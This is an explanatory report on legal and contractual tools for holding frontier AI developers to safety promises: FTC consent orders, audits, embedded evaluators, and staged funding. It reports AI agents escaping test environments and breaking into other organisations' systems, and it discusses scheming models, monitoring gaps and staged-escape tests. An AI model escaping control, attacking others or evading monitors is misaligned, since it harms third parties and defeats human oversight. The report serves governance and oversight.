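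An appeals court overturned a ruling that had dismissed Meta's lawsuit and sent the case back to the lower court. Meta again asked the court there to stop the FTC from reopening the 2020 order, and the government opposed the request in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The government argued that Meta had settled in 2020 knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, with a court reviewing the change afterward. That is a good legal argument, but almost three years after the FTC proposed the changes, the two sides were still arguing over whether it could consider them.

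### The tests for changing an order

#### Court decrees

The leading case on changing a consent decree is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), which concerned a jail in Boston. In 1979 local officials agreed to build a new jail with single cells for people awaiting trial. The number of prisoners then grew faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two men in some of the cells. The Supreme Court ruled that a party seeking to modify a decree must show a significant change in the facts or the law, and that the new terms must be "suitably tailored" to that change. A party normally can't rely on a change it expected when it signed the decree.

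A decree might copy the investor's 30-day testing clause. If a competitor then started releasing models faster, the developer would probably fail this legal test, because it must have expected competition. If computing became so cheap that the clause's threshold covered every minor product, the developer would have a better case. The judge could then raise the threshold but would have little reason to abolish the testing requirement.

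The authority and the company may also agree that the decree should end. A judge still has to approve, although few insist on keeping a decree that neither side wants. In 2020 a New York judge granted the Justice Department's request to end decrees that had restricted the big film studios' dealings with cinemas since the 1940s. Independent cinemas objected and lost, but the judge gave her reasons in a public decision.

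#### The FTC's own orders

The FTC can change its orders without a judge's approval. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act allows it to alter or cancel an order when changed conditions of fact or law, or the public interest, require it. The FTC's *Order Denying Petition to Reopen*, a July 2025 decision about Sheffield, explains both grounds.

A company subject to an order can petition under FTC Rule 2.51 to have it changed or set aside. The petition must include detailed facts, the public gets 30 days to comment, and the commissioners must rule within 120 days. The FTC can also reopen an order on its own initiative under Rule 3.72. It tells the company what change it proposes and why, and the company has 30 days to answer. If the company raises a real dispute about the facts, the FTC may have to hold a hearing.

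Sheffield couldn't use Rule 2.51, although the order was largely about him, because Exxon was the only company bound by it and didn't join his petition. The commissioners held that being affected by an order isn't enough, so he could only ask them to act on their own initiative. The same reasoning would apply to a charity that wanted the FTC to tighten an AI developer's order.

Rule 3.72 mainly protects the company. The company can oppose stricter terms that the FTC proposes and then go to court, as Meta did. But if the FTC wants to cancel the order, the company will usually agree and waive its rights, which leaves no one to request a hearing.

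### When the authority lets go

#### The oil executives

In 2025 the FTC canceled two consent orders that had kept two oil executives off the boards of the companies buying theirs. Chevron, which was buying its rival Hess for $53 billion, had promised a board seat to Hess's head, John Hess. Exxon, which was buying Pioneer for $64.5 billion, had promised one to Pioneer's head, Scott Sheffield. The FTC alleged that both men had encouraged the oil cartel OPEC, or other producers, to hold down output, and said that a seat on a bigger company's board would give them more influence. Chevron and Exxon agreed to keep them off their boards.

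The commissioners made both orders final in January 2025 by votes of 3–2, just before President Trump took office. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Trump then made Ferguson chairman and dismissed the two Democratic commissioners. On 17 July, the FTC voted 3–0 to cancel the Chevron order, which had required nine years of compliance reports. Hess joined Chevron's board within weeks. The FTC also voted 3–0 to cancel the Exxon order, this time on its own initiative and with Exxon's consent.

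The FTC's *Order Granting Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* gives the new majority's reasons in the Chevron case. An antitrust complaint about a merger must show that the merger itself is likely to harm competition. The FTC had complained almost entirely about one man's statements, and by Ferguson's count the two companies together had only about 2% of the world oil market. The new majority said its predecessors had turned merger review into an "extortion racket" by threatening to delay a deal on a legal theory that would have failed in court. The majority also said the companies had been willing to give up one board seat to close a $53 billion transaction.

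Public Citizen's *Comments in Response to Chevron/Hess and Sheffield (Pioneer) Petitions*, which the consumer group filed before the decisions, argued that the evidence against both men was strong. It also warned that settlements lose their value if either side can keep renegotiating them, and linked the petitions to a broader "campaign of corporate clemency". The FTC acknowledged the public interest in orders staying final but said keeping a baseless one would do more damage.

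The commissioners' criticism of the unusual antitrust theory was reasonable, but Public Citizen's point about finality is still serious, and Exxon's case illustrates it well. Exxon completed its purchase in May 2024, the day after the FTC announced the settlement, and got rid of the condition the next year.

These cases complicate the earlier advice to ask for conditions while leverage is high. The FTC won the board bans because both companies badly wanted to close their deals, but it had based each ban on a weak complaint, which gave the next majority a respectable reason to cancel it. An authority that wants a condition to last needs facts and a legal claim that a hostile successor would find hard to dismiss.

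#### Rytr

The FTC's reversal on Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, is more directly relevant to AI developers. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of offering a tool that could produce detailed fake customer reviews, and some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature, and the commissioners made the order final on 16 December, with Ferguson and Holyoak again dissenting.

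On 22 December 2025, the FTC canceled its order against Rytr. The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published a fake review or that Rytr knew its customers would use them to deceive people. The tool also had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. In his 2024 dissent, Ferguson wrote that the theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

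The original majority argued in the complaint that the feature had little or no legitimate use and could generate large numbers of convincing reviews, whether or not they were true. That is a fair description of the risk, and the feature, unlike a pencil, can write thousands of reviews by itself. But the new majority was right that a complaint about deception is stronger if it identifies someone who was deceived.

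The FTC's second reason for canceling Rytr's order was the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the agency to review all its orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The cancellation was the FTC's first step under that instruction, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. A developer under a later FTC safety order could ask for the same treatment.

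Only Ferguson and Mark Meador took part. The other three seats on the five-member commission were empty (Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025), so there was nobody else to write a dissent. Rytr had consented and waived its procedural rights, so the FTC didn't need to wait 30 days for an answer. Ferguson and Meador were still the only commissioners voting in October 2026, when the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices (National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*).

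### AI developers and the FTC's inquiry

No frontier AI developer appears to be under a consent decree that covers the safety of its models or who controls the company. Meta's order covers privacy, as does a 20-year order that Google accepted in 2011 over its social network Buzz. An authority could enforce either order if an AI product misused personal data, but could not use it to stop a developer from testing a dangerous model carelessly.

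The FTC is investigating AI developers' safety practices. On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group both companies had used to analyze such incidents. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

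*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched its share offering to investors. Individuals at other AI companies, which the FTC didn't name, received similar demands. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By 4 November, the FTC had not announced a complaint, settlement or other formal action against Anthropic.

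#### What an FTC settlement might contain

Ferguson's record gives some idea of what he would accept. He has said developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacking, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Infobae reports that he thinks the logs showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own. This would help the FTC distinguish a case against a developer from the one against Rytr, because the developer's own tests would have caused the harm, rather than a customer misusing a tool.

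The FTC also promised in the Rytr decision to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. A settlement over false claims about safeguards would fit that policy. It might require the developer to describe its tests accurately, secure its testing systems and report escapes to the FTC. Given his objections in the oil cases, Ferguson would probably be more reluctant to demand changes to a developer's board. Facebook did accept such changes in 2019, however, when a Republican chaired the FTC.

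#### What a state settlement might contain

State lawsuits could produce a decree that is harder to undo. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. A settlement would probably focus on protections for young users. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack is more likely to produce terms about testing. OpenAI Group is a defendant in that suit, so a decree could bind the company directly, unlike the 2025 memorandum.

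If the parties settled, they would ask the San Francisco court to enter the terms as a judgment. A company that intentionally violates an injunction issued under California's Unfair Competition Law can owe up to $6,000 per violation, plus any sanctions for contempt. A later attorney general who wanted to release OpenAI from the judgment would have to ask the judge. Under California law, the judge would look for a material change in the facts, a change in the law, or another reason that justice required the release.

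The attorney general could also ask OpenAI to repeat some of the memorandum's promises in the decree. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release is closely related to a case about unsafe testing, so a judge would probably accept it as a term. If OpenAI Group then released a model that the committee had told it to hold back, the attorney general could ask the court to hold it in contempt instead of suing over a contract. OpenAI would have good reason to resist, because it has already made that promise without a penalty attached. It might still agree to avoid a public trial about how its agents escaped.

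## Checking that conditions are kept

A judge can punish a developer for breaking a consent decree only after someone discovers and proves the breach. Investors and attorneys general have the same problem with covenants and memoranda. The chance of finding and proving a breach depends on the wording of the promise and on who can check whether the developer is keeping it.

### Turning a promise into a record

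Suppose a developer promises an investor that it will "prioritize safety when testing models". A year later a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers. The developer says it did prioritize safety and was unlucky, and the investor can't prove otherwise.

A checkable promise needs an act, a date, a record and a named person who certifies it. The investor's lawyers could replace the vague promise with a rule about hacking tests, in which a developer asks a model to break into computers to find out how dangerous the model is. In the 14 days before each test, someone from outside the test team must spend two days trying to break out of the test environment and write a report on what she tried and found. The head of security must sign the report before the test begins. Within ten days of the end of each quarter, he must send the investor a list of every test and certify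 that each one has a signed report.

Suppose the spring list shows 40 tests and the investor asks for the reports. The developer produces 38, and one of them is dated two days after its test began. The investor can count these three breaches without knowing anything about AI.

The list may be incomplete, so the clause should let the investor compare it with a record that the test teams don't control, such as the cloud provider's bills. If the list has 40 large test jobs and the bills show 46, someone has to explain the other six. The developer's lawyers will want the head of security to certify "to the best of my knowledge", but an executive who asked no questions can sign that honestly. The investor should make him certify that he asked every test team's leader in writing. If he knowingly signs a false certificate, the investor may have a fraud claim against him personally.

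A rule that is easy to check can also be easy to satisfy without doing any good. For example, the tester could do nothing for two days and still write a tidy report. To discourage this, the investor could ask for the right to have its own expert repeat one randomly chosen breakout attempt each year. The contract should also require the developer to report any escape, whatever the cause, because a developer could follow every step and still lose control of a model.

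### Who does the looking

The table compares the people who might notice a breach.

| Source of information | Who chooses and pays | What they can see | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to investors | The developer, whose staff write them | Whatever the contract requires | The investor |
| An appointed director | The holder of the right chooses; the company usually pays | Board papers, and company records on request | The board, and the investor if confidentiality terms allow |
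| Meetings with officials | The developer sends its own executives | What those executives know and will discuss | The attorney general's office |
| A subpoena | The official, at public expense | Relevant documents that exist, except legally privileged ones | The official, and the public if a case reaches court |
| An outside assessor | Usually the developer chooses; some assessors take no fee | What the agreement allows | The developer, then the public after redactions |
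| A statutory auditor | In Illinois, the developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer, then the state and the public |
| A whistleblower | Nobody | What the job happens to reveal | An official, a director or a journalist |

The developer controls the first source almost completely and has a lot of influence over most of the others. A subpoena is the main exception because the official decides what to ask for. But a company can hand over little information in response, as California accuses OpenAI of doing, and an official who has never seen the company's files may not know what is missing.

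Whistleblowers can reveal things that nobody planned to show an outsider, but they risk their careers by doing so. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose vested shares for criticizing the company. An investor can ask a company to promise that no employment or severance agreement will stop staff from speaking to the board, a regulator or the outside evaluator. Illinois will protect some AI workers by law from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovered an escape might fall outside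 that definition.

### How well outside checks have worked

The FTC reviewed all 89 merger orders it issued from 2006 to 2012 and concluded that they were generally effective (FTC 2017). Most of the orders made the merging companies sell part of their business to preserve competition. For 50 orders, staff interviewed companies in the market and collected sales data. For another 15, they sent questionnaires to the buyers of the businesses sold, and for 24 drug-industry orders they relied on public data and what the agency already knew. An order counted as a success if competition stayed at or returned to its pre-merger level. By that standard, 83% of the 50 orders studied through interviews and sales data succeeded, including some in which competition was slow to recover.

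Crowell & Moring's *FTC Issues Report Evaluating Merger Remedies* (2017) put the overall success rate of the FTC's remedies at 80%. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* (2017) stressed that close to 20% of the orders in the detailed group had failed, and its title implies a second criticism, that the FTC was evaluating its own work. The economist John Kwoka was more pessimistic in a 2014 book that compared published studies of individual mergers. He found that prices often rose even after mergers approved with conditions, and that they rose more when the condition was a promise about conduct than when it was the sale of a business. FTC economists replied that his sample was too small to support this.

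The FTC's success rate probably overstates how often governance conditions would succeed. The agency's acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen, singled out sales of ongoing businesses as particularly successful. Unlike a sale, a promise about testing needs checking for as long as it lasts. The FTC once had trouble getting a full picture even of sales. FTC (2015) described an earlier study in which staff asked 50 buyers for voluntary interviews and 37 agreed. The other 13 may have included the buyers who were doing worst.

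Facebook's 2012 privacy order is a less encouraging precedent. The order required outside assessments, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do them. For the two years to February 2017, PwC reported that the company's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica. In a 2019 lawsuit, the government alleged that Facebook's controls on app developers had been inadequate for years. Megan Gray, a lawyer who examined PwC's reports in 2018, pointed out that they were assessments rather than audits, so the assessor could rely largely on managers' assertions. The 2019 settlement required Facebook's new assessor to do its own sampling and testing.

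PwC may have done exactly what the order asked. But an auditor chosen and paid by the company it checks has a reason not to look too closely. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied this problem in an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but when the researchers had the chimneys retested, they found that 59% did.

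The economists then put about half of 473 factories under different rules. Under these rules, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate work. They became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several rules together, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from rechecking. Someone drafting a condition for an AI developer can use both. The developer could pay into an account managed by a third party, which could also pick the evaluator from an agreed list.

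Prosecutors or judges impose monitors on some companies after wrongdoing, but there is little good evidence about how well monitors work. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its settlements with companies, many of which included monitors, were effective. Simply comparing companies with and without monitors wouldn't show whether monitors work, because prosecutors impose them on the companies they trust least. Outsiders can rarely judge monitors' work for themselves. In 2017, for example, a federal appeals court refused a customer's request to see a monitor's report on the bank HSBC.

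### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Nobody can enforce these pledges, but the terms the two companies then agreed with evaluators show what a developer will accept in practice.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR staff have office space, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's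 findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. An evaluator in the lowest tier studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report.

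METR had already spent about 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under a separate arrangement that began before the pledge. The results, published on 5 November, show both the value and the limits of deep access. Anthropic's public risk report in August had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),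 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An investor with only the public report could not have found any of this. But readers had to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speedup could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair worry, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. A contract could require a second evaluator,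 bound by the same confidentiality terms, to read the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusions.

#### OpenAI

In September, OpenAI released principles for outside assessors that included time for a developer to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). That makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but the agreement should set a limit, such as the 90 days that many security researchers give software companies. Otherwise a developer could delay an embarrassing report for as long as it was still fixing something.

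OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Each has a different job.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects which employees it may interview |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | The first phase covers that run only |
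| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | The pilot lasts six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has negotiated fairly good terms for publication. Its six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's access to people is weaker. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* adds that if an employee who isn't on the approved list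 approaches Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably deter employees from reporting a manager's mistake.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of an assessor's team. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot falls short of what Altman had pledged. On the published terms he is right, though the pilot is only two weeks old. The assessors had signed agreements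 by mid-November, but none appears to have published results, and METR had only a preliminary agreement for its second project, a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Unlike PwC, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. But it does accept free use of the companies' models, and it can't study a developer that stops inviting it in. Goodfire is in a more awkward position because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned OpenAI down. An investor who wants an evaluator to watch OpenAI on its behalf should ask for a promise that OpenAI won't buy or hire the evaluator for, say, two years after its report. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot already provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

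### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers, and is the only state to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later.

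The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms. The engrossed bill gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may forbid copying.

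The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it fell short and how strong its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even if the attorney general requests the report, the bill allows redactions. That seems a poor arrangement, since the attorney general has to decide whether to sue and can keep the report confidential. A better clause would require the auditor to send the full report directly to the attorney general.

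The bigger limitation is that each developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it and met the law's other disclosure rules. A developer whose framework required almost no testing could do almost none and still get a clean report on that point. The framework has to address certain subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risks of using models internally, but the developer decides how demanding to be.

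Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the attorney general can pursue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies, at $500 million, and is trivial for OpenAI. An investor could make the audit matter much more by withholding part of its funding until the developer passes. That would also give the developer a stronger reason to choose a lenient auditor, so the investor should insist on approving the choice.

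### What the company itself has missed

An auditor who reads a developer's incident log will find only the incidents that the developer noticed. If California is right that OpenAI learned of its agents' July attack from Hugging Face days later, OpenAI could have honestly given an auditor a list of escapes during those days that omitted the largest one.

Laws that require developers to report incidents have the same gap. The Illinois bill gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the 72 hours start only when the developer learns enough to believe that one has happened. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified anyway, because under the bill a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury, or if the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

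Outside evaluators can look for missed incidents in the raw records of what a model did. METR plans to do this at OpenAI, searching for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. The volume of records makes this difficult. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or left out key details, according to Mother Jones. Evaluators also can't check an agent's actions this way unless someone set up a system to record them.

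An evaluator can also test the monitoring by staging escapes without warning the security team. If the team catches 14 of 20, it is probably missing about three in ten, a figure the investor can put in a contract. Catching all 20 would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a team that misses one escape in seven would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. The test also covers only the kinds of escape the evaluator thought of, and a new model may find another.

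The remaining sources are the victim of an attack and the cloud company whose machines carried it, which both have records that the developer doesn't control. Illinois must set up a way for the public to report incidents to the state. A contract could similarly require the developer to publish a contact address, answer any report of an attack within 24 hours, and send a copy of each report to the outside evaluator.

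## Keeping conditions in force once leverage has passed

Catching a breach changes a developer's behavior only if getting caught costs enough. Suppose an investment agreement requires a developer to wait six weeks before it releases a model, and skipping the wait would earn it $400 million. The investor has a 30% chance of discovering the breach, proving it and collecting a penalty. A developer that cared only about money would keep its promise if

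chance of enforcement × loss if enforced > gain from the breach

The loss therefore has to exceed $400 million ÷ 0.3, or about $1.33 billion. Raising the chance of enforcement can be easier than raising the penalty. If that chance were 80%, a loss of just over $500 million would be enough.

Suppose the investor's only threat is to withhold a $5 billion payment. If another investor would supply the money on terms 5% worse, losing the payment costs the developer only $250 million. At a 30% chance of enforcement, the expected loss is $75 million, so the threat deters only breaches that would earn less than that. To deter the $400 million breach, losing the payment would have to cost the developer $1.33 billion, which means replacement terms about 27% worse.

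A developer's outside options weaken an investor's leverage because they limit what the developer loses if that investor walks away. Those options change with the market, and OpenAI had better ones in March 2026 than in the autumn. Breaking a condition may also change them, since some investors will avoid a developer that breaks its promises, while others may prefer one that releases products sooner.

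The formula also treats the developer as a single person. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may skip the delay even if doing so will probably lose the company money. A penalty on the people who make the decision can therefore be much smaller than one on the company.

### What a court can still order

If the threat fails and the developer breaks its promise, the investor or attorney general can ask a court for one of four remedies.

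| Remedy | What the court does | Main difficulty after closing |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Forbids an act, such as releasing a model | The claimant has to reach a judge before the release |
| Specific performance | Orders the developer to do what it promised | Judges avoid orders that they would have to keep supervising |
| Damages | Makes the developer pay for the claimant's loss | A shareholder may have profited from the breach |
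| Unwinding | Reverses the deal and returns the money, shares or assets | Other people have relied on the deal |

Specific performance works best when the promised act is simple. In *IBP v. Tyson Foods* (2001), a Delaware judge ordered Tyson to complete its purchase of the meatpacking company IBP after Tyson tried to back out. Tyson had to buy identified shares on agreed terms, so anyone could tell whether it had obeyed. A judge could just as easily order a developer to restore a safety committee's access to test results.

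Unwinding a completed deal is the most powerful remedy and the slowest. El Paso Natural Gas bought a rival pipeline company in 1957, and the Justice Department sued the same year. In 1964 the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up the company "without delay", but El Paso didn't do so until 1974.

A deal becomes less likely to be unwound as more people rely on it. The day after OpenAI's recapitalization, a court could have ordered the same shareholders to swap their new shares back for their old rights. Five months later, other investors had put in $122 billion on the understanding that they were buying ordinary shares. Employees had made plans around their shares, and suppliers had signed contracts expecting the company to be able to raise money. A judge who undid the structure would have to decide what each of them got back, although few of them had done anything wrong. Elon Musk asked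 for the structure to be undone, but Ruwitch (2026) reported that the jury's verdict interrupted a hearing on possible remedies, so nobody knows whether Judge Gonzalez Rogers would have thought it practical.

A claimant can keep a deal reversible by asking the court early for an order that preserves the status quo. When California challenged a merger of two supermarket groups in 1988, a judge ordered them to operate separately while the case continued. They were therefore still being run separately when the Supreme Court ruled in *California v. American Stores* (1990) that a court could break up a completed merger at a state's request. Someone challenging an AI developer's restructuring could ask for a similar order, or at least one requiring the developer to warn new investors about the lawsuit. Investors who bought after such a warning would have a weaker claim to protection if the court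 later undid the restructuring.

### Paying in stages

An investor can avoid much of this litigation by paying in installments, each due only if the developer has kept the condition so far. SoftBank used the same principle for a commercial purpose when it reserved the right to reduce its investment if OpenAI didn't restructure. The International Monetary Fund also pays out most of its loans in installments and reviews the borrowing government's policies before each one.

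The fund has often waived targets that governments missed, because cutting off a struggling country may cause the crisis that the loan was meant to prevent. An investor in an AI developer may likewise waive a condition if its earlier payments would lose value without the next one.

The threat also shrinks with every payment. Suppose the investor divides its $5 billion into five equal payments. Before the first, losing all of the money would cost the developer $250 million. After the fourth, losing the last payment would cost it $50 million, so a 30% chance of losing it would deter only breaches worth less than $15 million. A patient developer could wait until then to breach the conditions. The investor should therefore hold back the largest payment until after the release it is most worried about.

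### Votes and refunds that follow a breach

A company's charter can give investors extra voting rights if the company breaks a promise. The US Treasury used this device in the financial crisis, when it invested about $205 billion in 707 banks, mostly in preferred stock, which pays dividends before ordinary shares do. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could appoint up to two of its directors.

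The threat to appoint directors seems to have worked. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Pezone 2023) describes a study in which Pezone and three other economists counted how many dividends the banks had missed at the end of each quarter. They found 3.4% fewer cases of five missed dividends than of four, but 24% fewer cases of six than of five. Banks apparently found the money just before the Treasury could intervene. After the Treasury announced in 2013 that it had given up appointing directors, banks that had not yet reached the limit let their capital ratios fall.

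The Treasury rarely used its right to appoint bank directors, doing so at only 16 of the 162 banks that qualified. Banking Exchange, writing when the count was 15, reported that the Treasury chose banks partly by whether it had invested at least $25 million in them. One small bank, Saigon National, missed all 17 of its dividends and declined even to let a Treasury observer attend its board meetings.

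Although the Treasury carried out its threat only about one time in ten, the threat affected the banks a great deal, perhaps because managers feared the consequences for themselves. After Treasury directors arrived, chief executives' pay fell, while profits and loan quality improved. The economists do not claim that the directors caused these changes. Still, a chief executive who might lose pay or independence has a personal reason to keep the company's promises, even if shareholders would gain from a breach.

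A bank could miss five dividends before the Treasury gained any power, and a developer given a similar allowance would probably use it. One breach of a promise about dangerous models should be enough to trigger the power. The developer could still deny the breach, so the charter should name an arbitrator to decide within, say, 14 days. Otherwise the new directors might spend a year in court trying to take their seats.

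A redemption right lets an investor demand its money back after a breach. The Gates Foundation, which invests in drug companies to help poor patients, reserves the right to withdraw an investment if the company isn't fulfilling the agreed charitable purposes, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation's health strategies, 'global access agreements' fail* argues that the foundation's agreements with these companies failed in the COVID-19 pandemic. It says the foundation has an obligation as well as a right to take back its money if an investment stops serving its charitable purpose. But pulling money out of a vaccine maker may delay the vaccine, which makes the threat hard to carry out.

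The company may also have spent the money. In 2000 the fund SV Investment Partners bought $26.6 million of preferred stock in ThoughtWorks, a software company, with a right to be repaid after five years. By 2010 the fund was claiming about $67 million, of which ThoughtWorks had paid about $4 million. In *SV Investment Partners v. ThoughtWorks* (2010), a Delaware judge ruled for ThoughtWorks because the contract required it to pay only out of "funds legally available" and the company could not safely raise more. An AI developer that has committed its cash to chips and data centers could make the same argument. The investor could ask the developer to keep part of the money in a separate account, but that would leave less to spend on the business.

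### Consent and notice

An outsider's veto over amendments, like the nonprofit's in the testing clause, stops the investor and the developer from agreeing between themselves to weaken any of these rights. In 2018, the two owners of the German search engine Ecosia similarly gave a nonprofit, the Purpose Foundation, a veto share so that they could no longer sell the company or take out its profits.

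How well the veto works depends on the outsider who holds it. In 2019 the Russian search company Yandex gave a "Public Interest Foundation" a special share, with the power to temporarily replace Yandex's managers. Fortune (2025) reported that outside observers regard the foundation as a proxy for the Russian government. A developer could undermine a nonprofit's veto more subtly by funding the nonprofit's research or hiring its best staff. An agreement can forbid both and name a second nonprofit to take over the veto if the first loses its independence.

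A right to advance notice gives its holder time to go to court before a change takes effect. After cases like El Paso's, Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 1976, which makes companies report large mergers and generally wait 30 days before completing them. The antitrust agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information, but California's attorney general can't extend the 21-day notice period in OpenAI's memorandum once it has begun.

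Companies can avoid a notice rule by arranging a deal it doesn't cover. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and agreed to pay about $650 million, largely to license its technology, but didn't buy the company. The press later reported that the FTC was examining whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a merger review. A notice clause should therefore cover results, such as losing most of the safety staff or handing control of a model to someone else, as well as specific transactions.

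### The U.S. Steel golden share

A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, veto rights far out of proportion to the money invested. Britain used golden shares to keep influence over the defense company BAE and the air traffic control provider NATS after privatizing them (Bauerle Danzman, 2025, *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*).

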